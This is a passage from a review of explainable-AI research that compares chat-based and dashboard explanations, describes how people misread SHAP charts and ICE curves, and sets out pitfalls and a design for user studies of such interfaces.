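Language models can also explain software that isn't a classifier. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) used a planning program that looks for a schedule to meet a set of goals. Participants planned a family's afternoon with 19 goals, such as going shopping, cooking dinner and taking the children to a match, and not enough time for all of them.

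The explanations described conflicts, which are sets of goals that can't all be met together but become possible if any one is dropped. If the match and cooking both have to happen in the evening, those two goals form a conflict. The full task contained 224 conflicts. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the plan with the highest total. The program and the language models weren't given the points, so their explanations could identify which goals conflicted but not which to give up.

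Of the 131 participants, 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers from templates. The other 66 could type questions or click suggested ones, and language models interpreted the questions and worded the answers. The same algorithm computed the conflicts for both groups.

| Result | Templates | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the best plan (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
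| People who found the best possible plan | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The 0.3-point difference in plan value was not significant, so it doesn't support Fouilhé and colleagues' description, at one point, of the study as evidence of better performance with language models. People rated the language-model version as significantly more helpful. It also saved them work, because a single question such as "Can I enforce any other goals?" made the system check every remaining goal. On average, their 11.4 questions triggered 41.7 queries to the algorithm.

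Plan value measures participants' decisions, not their understanding of the problem. The researchers didn't ask participants to predict which goals would conflict, so it is unknown whether one version taught them more than the other.

In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to find better plans (a correlation of 0.33), but in the template group they didn't (−0.16). Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit from engaging with the language-model version. But people chose how much to ask, as Mindlin and colleagues' best learners did, so more diligent people could have both asked more questions and found better plans.

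### What counted as dialogue

These studies use "dialogue" or "conversation" for quite different things, and the group they compare it with varies just as much.

| Study | How people asked | Who or what answered | What the comparison group had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindlin and colleagues | Clicked preset questions | Prepared answers | The same answers in a report |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Typed | A language model with access to the prediction model | A written guide to the same charts |
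| Zhang and colleagues | Typed | A hidden human expert | A short page and 15 minutes to read it |
| *Conversational Explanations* | Typed | EMCEE or LLaVA-1.5 | A short page and 15 minutes to read it |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Typed or clicked suggestions | Language models and a planning algorithm | A fixed list of questions with template answers |

The dialogue group in the income experiment clicked preset questions, as did the comparison group in the planning study. Both planning groups could choose what to ask and saw their questions and answers in a chat layout. Because both groups had that choice, a null result between them can't be evidence against the benefit that Mindlin and colleagues found.

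In the two experiments with image classifiers, unlike the others, the conversation brought in new information. The gains in those two experiments are a good reason to give confused users a person or system to ask, but they provide little evidence about whether the loan officer with seven buttons would learn more than the one with the full page.

A good human explainer also notices when a listener is lost and changes approach, which preset answers can't do. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), researchers instructed a language model to check people's understanding of a topic and adjust its support as it explained. The model did this to some extent, but inconsistently and without adapting much to the person.

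Users of current systems therefore have to recognise their own confusion and turn it into a question. In a pilot for the planning study, people without expertise often struggled to do this and asked only a narrow range of questions, so the researchers added clickable suggestions. In the main study, people who were free to type anything chose a suggestion 62% of the time.

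## Correcting wrong conclusions drawn from explanations

Users can't ask about a confusion they haven't noticed, and some confusions are hard to notice because they start from a correct reading of the explanation. For example, an applicant sees on a SHAP chart that her income lowered her score, and concludes that a higher income would raise it. She may be right, but the chart doesn't show how her score would change if her income did.

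### Two inferences that don't follow

This example uses two simplified models in which each income adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the applicant's other details. It assumes that the four incomes in the table are equally common.

| Income | Added by model A | Added by model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| £30,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| £40,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| £60,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
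| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The applicant earns £30,000. Both models add 0.20 for this, which is 0.05 below the average, so her income has a SHAP value of −0.05 in both. If her income rose to £40,000, her score would go up by 0.10 in model A and down by 0.10 in model B. The neural network in the capital-gains example had a dip like the one in model B, though such a dip may seem odd.

SHAP values measure each feature's contribution relative to a baseline, so they don't show what would happen if an applicant's income changed. A negative value also doesn't mean that the feature is low. For example, someone who already uses most of their available credit may lose points for it, and using more would probably lower their score further.

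*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, unless users know more about the model, no rule for reading a feature's SHAP value is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether to raise or lower that feature. The same is true of any method whose attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline and, if no features interact, give each feature the attribution it would get alone. This is because, for any attribution value and any way the output might respond to small changes in the feature, one can construct a model that has both.

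The theorem assumes a flexible type of model, such as a neural network, and describes the worst case. Trained models might not reach that worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other methods that only consider small changes around the case did much better on some of the tabular data. With a linear model, users can work out from a SHAP value whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the prediction, but only if they also know whether the applicant's value for that feature is above or below average. A what-if analysis or an ICE curve shows this directly.

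Readers of ICE curves often wrongly assume that the steepest curve belongs to the most important feature. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100, adding one point for each percentage point of payments made on time and subtracting two points for each loan. The payment curve looks twice as steep as the loan curve if the charts are equally wide and run from 60% to 100% of payments and from 0 to 10 loans. But suppose an applicant makes 91% of her payments on time and has eight loans, while the averages are 90% and three. Compared with the average, her payment record raises her score by one point and her loans lower it by ten.

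The steepest curve marks the most important feature only under some definitions of "important". *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) proposes measuring a feature's importance by how much its partial dependence curve varies, so a feature with a flat curve counts as unimportant. This definition is reasonable for someone who wants to know how strongly a feature can affect predictions in general. But the applicant wants to know what lowered her own score, and she can't learn that from the steepness of a curve.

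Even a true, plainly worded reason can lead to bad advice. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied language models that explain why a system of exact rules denied a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which is enough for a rejection. The language model mentioned only the assets, so a family that reduced them and reapplied would be rejected again because of the home. Of 17,859 explanations that completely covered at least one true reason, 37% would have led to another rejection no matter how the person changed the facts cited. Asking the model for every rule that applied reduced the problem.

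### Easy explanations can still mislead

An out-of-scope question is one that the displayed explanation cannot answer, so the correct reply is "cannot tell". If a test has no such questions, people who read a chart correctly but then draw wrong conclusions like the two above still get full marks.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people in the UK both kinds of question. The models were a decision tree and a logistic regression that predicted disease risk from at most seven measurements. Each participant saw four explanations of one model. For each explanation, they judged one statement that it settled and one that it didn't, choosing "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The table shows how many chose correctly. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the paper's regression results.

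| Explanation | Answerable statement | Out-of-scope statement |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how two features affect one prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Global feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The full model, as a tree or an equation | 50% | about 27% |

Random guessing would score 33%, so people did worse than chance on the out-of-scope statements for three of the four explanations. For example, after seeing how glucose and body mass index affected the prediction for one person, many misjudged whether these were the most influential of the seven features.

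Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their data support this only weakly. People did significantly better with counterfactuals than with the other types of explanation. However, they did not do significantly worse with the two easiest explanations than with the full model, which they rated the hardest to understand. The results do suggest that understanding an explanation does little to protect people from being misled, because those who got more of the answerable statements right were not significantly better at recognising the out-of-scope ones.

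With feature importance and the full model, people who misjudged the out-of-scope statement were significantly more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell.

### Adding explanations didn't reliably correct people

In 2026, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning to find out how they arrive at such conclusions. The interviews were about a small neural network that used six features to score requests for a higher credit card limit. An applicant called Alex had scored 31 and needed 50. Participants saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time, and tried to answer the same four questions from each. The table shows how many of the nine drew a conclusion that the explanation couldn't support.

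| Question | SHAP | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on Alex's score? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did a feature's current value raise or lower the score? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
| If the feature increased, would the score rise or fall? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

Participants usually interpreted an explanation correctly when it contained the information they needed. When it didn't, they rarely noticed and instead made an assumption about how the method worked. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes were the most important. All nine ranked features by the size or shape of their ICE curves and expected Alex's curves to apply to other applicants.

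The researchers call such explanations "leaky", a term from software engineering, because users need to know hidden details of the method to tell which conclusions it supports. They may have overlooked one example. They treat ICE curves as sufficient for finding a change that would bring Alex to 50, but participants found such changes by adding up effects from several curves, which gives the wrong total if the features interact.

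The researchers then put all three explanations on a dashboard, which gave participants the information they needed to answer every question. Many still relied on the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as evidence that ICE curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

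The next system was an ordinary conversational explainer, which matched each question to a suitable method but didn't explain why the first explanation couldn't answer the question. One participant read the SHAP values and still believed that the counterfactual's features were the important ones. Another insisted on using ICE curves to rank features because the curves also showed the effect of changes.

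These interviews show how a misreading can survive, but Xuan and colleagues don't report how many wrong conclusions each interface corrected, so we can't tell how often this happens. Participants had explained their first answers aloud before they saw the dashboard, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. People who start with a dashboard might make fewer of these mistakes.

The interviews are still a setback for an idea the same group had proposed a year earlier. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) recommended pairing explanations so that each supplies the information people would otherwise wrongly infer from the other. They said the second explanation should add new information but overlap with the first enough for people to connect the two. One of their examples of a good pair was a local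 feature attribution with a counterfactual, and the dashboard in the interviews contained both.

### How the Explanation Navigator works

Xuan and colleagues built the Explanation Navigator to correct users' misreadings of explanations as well as answer their questions. They based it on teaching research, which has found that people revise a misconception more readily when a text states it and explains why it is wrong, in addition to giving the correct account.

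Suppose a user is looking at one of Alex's ICE curves and asks which factor mattered most. The system then takes four steps:

1. **Detect what the user wants to know.** A language model, GPT-5.1, identifies the question as a request to rank the features.
2. **Check it against the current explanation's scope.** The language model compares the request with notes that the researchers wrote about each method: what it is for, how it works and which conclusions it can't support. The notes on ICE curves rule out a ranking.
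3. **Explain why the inference fails.** The reply states that the curve comes from changing one factor and keeping the others fixed. It therefore shows how the score would change, but not how much each factor contributed to the current score.
4. **Supply an explanation that answers the question.** The system runs SHAP, and the chart appears in the chat with a sentence about why it suits the question. The ICE curve stays on the screen so that the user can compare the two.

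If the current explanation can answer the question, the system simply uses it.

The researchers' notes include misreadings from the interviews, so the system is best prepared for mistakes they had already seen. They checked a random sample of 100 from the 1,251 questions that people later asked the full system, and found that the language model had chosen the right tool for 83. They don't report how often it judged the scope correctly, although a wrong judgment could persuade a user to give up a valid conclusion.

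### Testing people after the chat closed

Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves for the same credit model. For each chart type, one group had only the chart and a short note about what it shows, another had a chat that stopped after step 3, and a third had the full Navigator. Each of the six groups had 51 to 54 people.

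All participants began with two sample applicants, and those with a chat had to ask at least five questions about each. The chat then closed, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. They could see the same type of chart as before, and one of the answer options was "cannot tell from this explanation". Six of the ten questions were out of scope.

| Share of correct answers | Chart only | Chat with steps 1–3 | Full Navigator |
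|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, out-of-scope questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, out-of-scope questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

All the differences between groups on out-of-scope questions were statistically significant. On answerable questions about ICE curves, the Navigator group scored 13.4 percentage points higher than the group with only the chart, a difference that was also significant.

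Navigator users recognised more than twice as many of the out-of-scope questions as people with only the chart, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the chart to understand. In the SHAP groups, people whose chat stopped after step 3 had learned that something was missing but hadn't received it, and they rated the chart as less detailed than the other two groups did.

### Other reasons for the improvement

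The Navigator groups did better on both answerable and out-of-scope questions, so chat users can't have simply learned to answer "cannot tell" regardless of the question. Someone who always chose that answer would score 60% overall by getting every out-of-scope question right, but would get every answerable question wrong.

They may still have memorised a rule, because the test used the same five types of question for both applicants. Anyone who remembered that a SHAP chart answers only the questions about ranking and current effect could recognise all six out-of-scope questions without knowing why the chart can't answer them.

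The instructions may also have helped the chat groups. Everyone read that they would judge whether the chart gave enough information, but only the chat groups got a page asking them to find out what the chart can and cannot show. That page included sample questions similar to those in the test. The chat groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people who had only the chart. The extra practice and time could explain part of both chat groups' advantage over the chart-only group.

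On the same page, about 78% of the questions people asked the two chats were out of scope. The researchers had encouraged them to explore the chart's limits, so it is hard to tell how often people go beyond an explanation in ordinary use.

The full Navigator raised recognition of out-of-scope questions by 16 points more than the other chat did for SHAP, and by 26 points more for ICE curves. Instructions and time don't explain the difference, because both groups had the same instructions, asked about a dozen questions and took almost equally long. This is the best evidence in the experiment that step 4 helps. It probably helps because people understand the limits of one explanation better when they can compare it with another that does answer their question.

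The evidence for step 3 is weaker because the experiment had no group with a dashboard or an ordinary chat. The researchers left out the ordinary chat because it hadn't reliably corrected people in the interviews, but nine interviews can't replace a comparison group. A written note, or a chat that supplied the second explanation without discussing the first, might have done just as well. Xuan and colleagues argue that describing an explanation's full scope in advance would burden users, but this test had only three types of question that people couldn't answer from each chart, and a note could cover those in three sentences.

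Recognising the limits of a chart is also different from understanding the model. Suppose an applicant predicts from a SHAP chart that paying more bills on time would raise her score. The test marks her wrong because the chart doesn't show this, but her prediction may well be true of the model. Another applicant who answers "cannot tell" knows what the chart leaves out, but hasn't shown that she knows what the model would do. Navigator users saw additional explanations that could have taught them what the model would do, and a simulation task would have shown whether they learned it.

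## How study design affects the comparison

In the Navigator experiment, the chat groups spent longer on the study than the chart-only group, so it was hard to tell how much the chat itself had helped. Other comparisons have the same problem. Small samples, exclusions and unequal content can also hide a real difference between interfaces or create a false one.

### When chat takes longer

He and colleagues report how long people in each group of the loan experiment spent on average.

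| Group | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Control | 22 |
| Dashboard | 34 |
| Personalised chat | 45 |
| Scripted chat | 52 |
| Language-model chat | 62 |

Dashboard users were significantly faster than all three chat groups, and the language-model group was significantly slower than the other two. Some of the extra time was probably spent typing and waiting, since the language-model chat made about 13 calls to GPT-4 for each application. Its users took 28 minutes longer than dashboard users and sent about 32 messages each, so the difference is less than a minute per message.

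Whether this extra time is a flaw in the comparison depends on the question. A bank that wants to know which interface leaves its loan officers better informed should let them take as long as they like, because the extra time is part of how chat works, but it should also weigh that time against what they learn. A researcher who wants to know whether conversation itself helps people learn has to give both groups the same time, since people might have learned just as much from another 18 minutes with the dashboard.

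In this experiment, scripted-chat users identified the model's important features no better than dashboard users did, despite taking 18 minutes longer. Either the extra time didn't help, or it made up for some weakness of the chat. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* nevertheless cites He and colleagues as evidence that chat reduces the time people need to find information. The TalkToModel experiment, in which people answered faster with chat, would have been a better source.

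Researchers can bias the comparison if they compare only chat and dashboard users who took equally long, or if they add time to a regression. In this case, 43 minutes was longer than average for dashboard users but shorter than average for scripted chat users, so a dashboard user who took that long may be unusually thorough and a chat user unusually hasty. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers distort their estimates when they control for something the treatment could have affected.

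It is better to assign the time at random, for example by giving some people 10 minutes and others 20 with each interface. The clock should stop while a chat is loading a reply, so that waiting doesn't use up learning time.

### How small a difference a study can detect

Researchers often express a difference between two groups in standard deviations so they can compare results from tests with different scales. If the standardised difference, d, is 0.5 and scores follow a normal distribution, the average chat user scores higher than about 69% of dashboard users.

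With n people in each group, the observed d varies by chance with a standard error of about √(2/n). It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of reaching that point (80% power), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors further out. So

smallest detectable d ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) = 2.80 × √(2/n)

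For 21 people per group, this gives 0.86. A correction for small samples raises it to 0.89. The table includes this correction.

| People per group | Smallest detectable d | Experiment with groups of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.89 | Kruschel and colleagues, if their groups were equal |
| 53 | 0.55 | Mindlin and colleagues |
| 61 | 0.51 | He and colleagues |
| 176 | 0.30 | None of these |
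| 394 | 0.20 | None of these |

To detect a difference half as large, researchers need about four times as many people.

Mindlin and colleagues state that their sample was large enough for a power of 0.8, but not what size of difference it could detect at that power. It works out to a standardized difference (d) of about 0.55. Their observed difference was almost the same size. Participants who could ask questions outscored those who read a report in 65% of pairs, which corresponds to a d of about 0.55 if scores are normally distributed. The true benefit could easily be smaller. With groups of this size, only an observed d of about 0.39 or more is significant, so if the true d were 0.3, any significant result in the right direction would exaggerate it.

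For the comparison of a chatbot with a written guide, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* reports a t statistic of 0.49 for understanding of the model. With 21 people per group, the standard error is √(2/21) ≈ 0.309, so

d ≈ 0.49 × 0.309 ≈ 0.15

95% interval ≈ 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.309, or roughly −0.45 to 0.76

On the eight-question test, this interval runs from about three-quarters of a question in favor of the written guide to one and a quarter questions in favor of the chatbot. It includes the 0.55 from the income experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other.

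The interval also shows that a much larger sample could change the estimate substantially, contrary to what Kruschel and colleagues expected. Even if the true effect size were exactly 0.15, an experiment with about 700 people per group would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

### Who drops out of the analysis

Random assignment balances groups only if researchers analyse everyone they assigned. Suppose 100 people use a chat, 100 read a report, and both interfaces work equally well. Each group has 60 careful people, who average 70% on the test, and 40 careless people, who average 50%, so both groups average 62%.

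The report is long, so 30 of its careless readers quit or fail an attention check, compared with 10 careless chat users. Among those who remain, report readers average 67% and chat users 63%, a four-point difference created entirely by the exclusions.

Zhou and Fishbach (2016) found in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* that people often quit online experiments, and at different rates in different conditions. Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* describes one of their examples, in which some participants had to justify their views on gun control. 36% of those participants dropped out, while nobody left the control group. Most of the dropouts opposed gun control, so writing a justification seemed to make people more supportive of it.

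In the income experiment, Mindlin and colleagues excluded nearly half of their recruits, which could have caused a similar bias in either direction. The exclusion rules may have removed different kinds of people from each group, even though the remaining groups were almost equal in size. The groups' similar scores on the first test are better evidence that they were comparable, although that test measured intuition about incomes, not patience with a long report.

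In the loan experiment, He and colleagues analysed data only from participants who passed every attention check, including those during the tasks. The average session lasted 22 minutes in one group and 62 in another, so some groups had much more time to lose concentration.

Excluding participants can bias a comparison even when each person uses both interfaces. Barbu and colleagues used this design in their heart-disease study and kept only half of their participants. If people who couldn't work the dashboard asked ChatGPT for the answers, for example, excluding them would make the dashboard look easier to use than it was.

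Researchers can avoid much of this problem by checking participants' attention before assigning them to an interface, as *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) points out. They can also reduce dropout. Zhou and Fishbach halved it with two instructions, one of which told people how important it was not to quit.

When participants drop out, researchers should report how many left each group. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) does this well. In one of its experiments, 7.9% of the control group dropped out after assignment, compared with 10.3% and 11.6% of the other two groups. The researchers tested whether these rates differed, then repeated their main analysis without the group that lost the most people and got nearly the same result.

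### Participants who use AI to answer

Barbu and colleagues' reasons for excluding participants included suspected AI use, which is a concern for any online study. Estimates of how common such use is vary widely.

The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with the studies those people had completed on Prolific, the recruitment platform that He, Mindlin, Kruschel and their colleagues used. About 68% of the participants had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but only 1% of their 712,930 submissions involved it. The true figure may be higher because most participants also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see. It may also be lower among Prolific users in general, because the researchers selected people who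 used ChatGPT every week.

Other researchers looked for signs of AI use in particular studies. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, compared what 928 people on Prolific had typed with what they submitted, and concluded that about 9% had probably used AI or other outside help. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk of using AI, mainly because of how they copied and pasted text. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

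Programs that complete whole surveys without a person seem to be rarer. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested ten platforms and detected such programs in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool, so the company had an interest in the result.

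Participants' use of AI to answer questions makes a real difference between interfaces harder to detect. If a share q of each group gives answers that the interface can't affect, the average difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − q, and researchers need about 1/(1 − q)² times as many participants. That is 2% more for q = 1% and 21% more for q = 9%. Asher and colleagues ran simulations using the rate they found and estimated that studies could need up to 30% more participants.

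Uneven AI use is more serious because it can create a false difference. Participants suspected of using AI in that study outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If 9% of one group gained that much from AI and nobody in the other group did, the first group's average would rise by 0.135 standard deviations, almost as much as the 0.15 in the bike-rental experiment. The gain would probably be smaller on a test about a particular model, because an outside chatbot lacks information about how that model behaves. But longer sessions may lead more participants to use AI, since Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid studies.

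Common safeguards don't catch everyone who uses AI. People whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were no faster than the others, so excluding people who rush would miss them. After copy and paste was disabled on Mechanical Turk, many answers were useless, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. Multiple-choice tests don't solve the problem either, because about half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

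### Unequal content and too many outcomes

Two interfaces can offer the same explanations while their users see different ones. In the income experiment, only the report readers were guaranteed to see every answer. In the loan experiment, one person might have opened two of the five explanations while another opened all five. Researchers therefore need to record which explanations each person opened, as well as which were available.

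Content is harder to match when a language model writes freely. Kruschel and colleagues' written guide covered the chatbot's planned topics, but the chatbot could also give new answers about particular cases.

Measuring many outcomes increases the chance of a false positive. He and colleagues describe at least 18, covering understanding, the usefulness of explanations, trust, engagement, reliance and accuracy. If the interfaces had no effect on any of them and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be

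1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%

He and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.0125, which lowers this to about 20%. The real figures are probably lower because many of the measures overlap.

Scripted-chat users were better than the control group at switching to correct advice, one of the chat's few favourable results, but the overall test for that measure (p = 0.026) does not meet the stricter threshold. The finding that explanations made people abandon more of their own correct decisions meets it easily.

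### Different users and newer language models

The right participants for a study depend on who will use the interface. Laypeople are suitable for testing an explanation meant for loan applicants, but they may be poor substitutes for loan officers, who know more about lending and can notice when a model's reason makes no sense. Participants in the loan experiment did the task for a single session, and only 22.5% of them had a background in machine learning.

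An officer might use the same dashboard every day for months. A short experiment includes all the effort of learning its layout but little of the later benefit, so it may underestimate the dashboard. Chat users may also learn which questions work best, so only a longer study can show which interface's users improve more with practice.

Recruiting professionals doesn't help much if the task is outside their field. Kruschel and colleagues required participants to have at least a year of work experience and a role that involved making decisions, but then asked them to predict bike rentals.

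Results for language-model chats also go out of date quickly. The loan experiment used GPT-4, which newer models have far surpassed. A current model would probably describe SHAP values more accurately and might respond faster, but it could also give more persuasive explanations for wrong advice, so the effect on over-reliance is hard to predict. Barbu and colleagues' test of six language models showed that results also depend on which current model researchers choose. Both problems are smaller for chats with preset questions and answers, like the one in the income experiment.

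### A design that separates interface, content and time

An experiment with eight groups could separate these causes. Researchers would explain one loan classifier with the same methods throughout, and randomly assign each person to:

- a chat or a dashboard
- 10 or 20 minutes with it
- a fixed set of explanations or a free choice among them

People given a fixed set would see the same explanations in the same order, either as chat replies or as dashboard panels. Each set should take less than 10 minutes to read, so that people given 20 minutes get more time but no more content. To make the sets realistic, researchers could record what people choose in a pilot study and show each recorded set in both formats. They could then run all eight groups at the same time, unlike in the loan experiment.

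| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Chat and dashboard, fixed sets | The effect of the format alone |
| Chat and dashboard, free choice | The format plus any difference in what people open |
| 10 and 20 minutes, fixed sets | More time with the same content |
| 10 and 20 minutes, free choice | More time plus the chance to open more |

If chat users did better only when they could choose freely, the benefit would probably come from choosing questions or from the explanations they chose. If users did equally well in both formats with 20 minutes but not with 10, time would be a more likely cause.

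Researchers would name the main outcome in advance, as the score on a simulation task that participants complete after the interface closes. They would check participants' attention and test their intuition before assigning them to groups. They would then try to test everyone they had assigned, including people who used the interface carelessly, and report any missing scores by group. They should also ask participants not to use outside AI, and should record any text that participants paste. They should keep people suspected of using outside AI in the main analysis and report separately how the result changes without them.

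With 88 people per group, each comparison in the table would have 176 people on each side, enough to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. A result near zero would rule out differences larger than about 0.2. Detecting whether the effect of the format depends on free choice is harder, because the effects with and without free choice would have to differ by about 0.42.

Adding a ninth group of 88 people who see only the model's predictions would show whether the explanations helped at all, and would bring the total to 792 people. At the average rate Mindlin and colleagues paid, £10.57 an hour, 45-minute sessions would cost about £6,300 before platform fees.

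This design is simplest with preset answers. To test a language model, researchers could record its replies in the pilot and show the same text beside the dashboard charts. They should include at least two models, because a result with one may not apply to another.

If there are too few loan officers for eight groups, a smaller study could have each officer use both interfaces, with a different classifier for each and the order varied. If officers' scores with the two interfaces had a correlation of 0.5, about 34 officers would be enough to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. They could use each interface for several weeks before the test, so that the result doesn't depend mainly on which is easier to learn on the first day.
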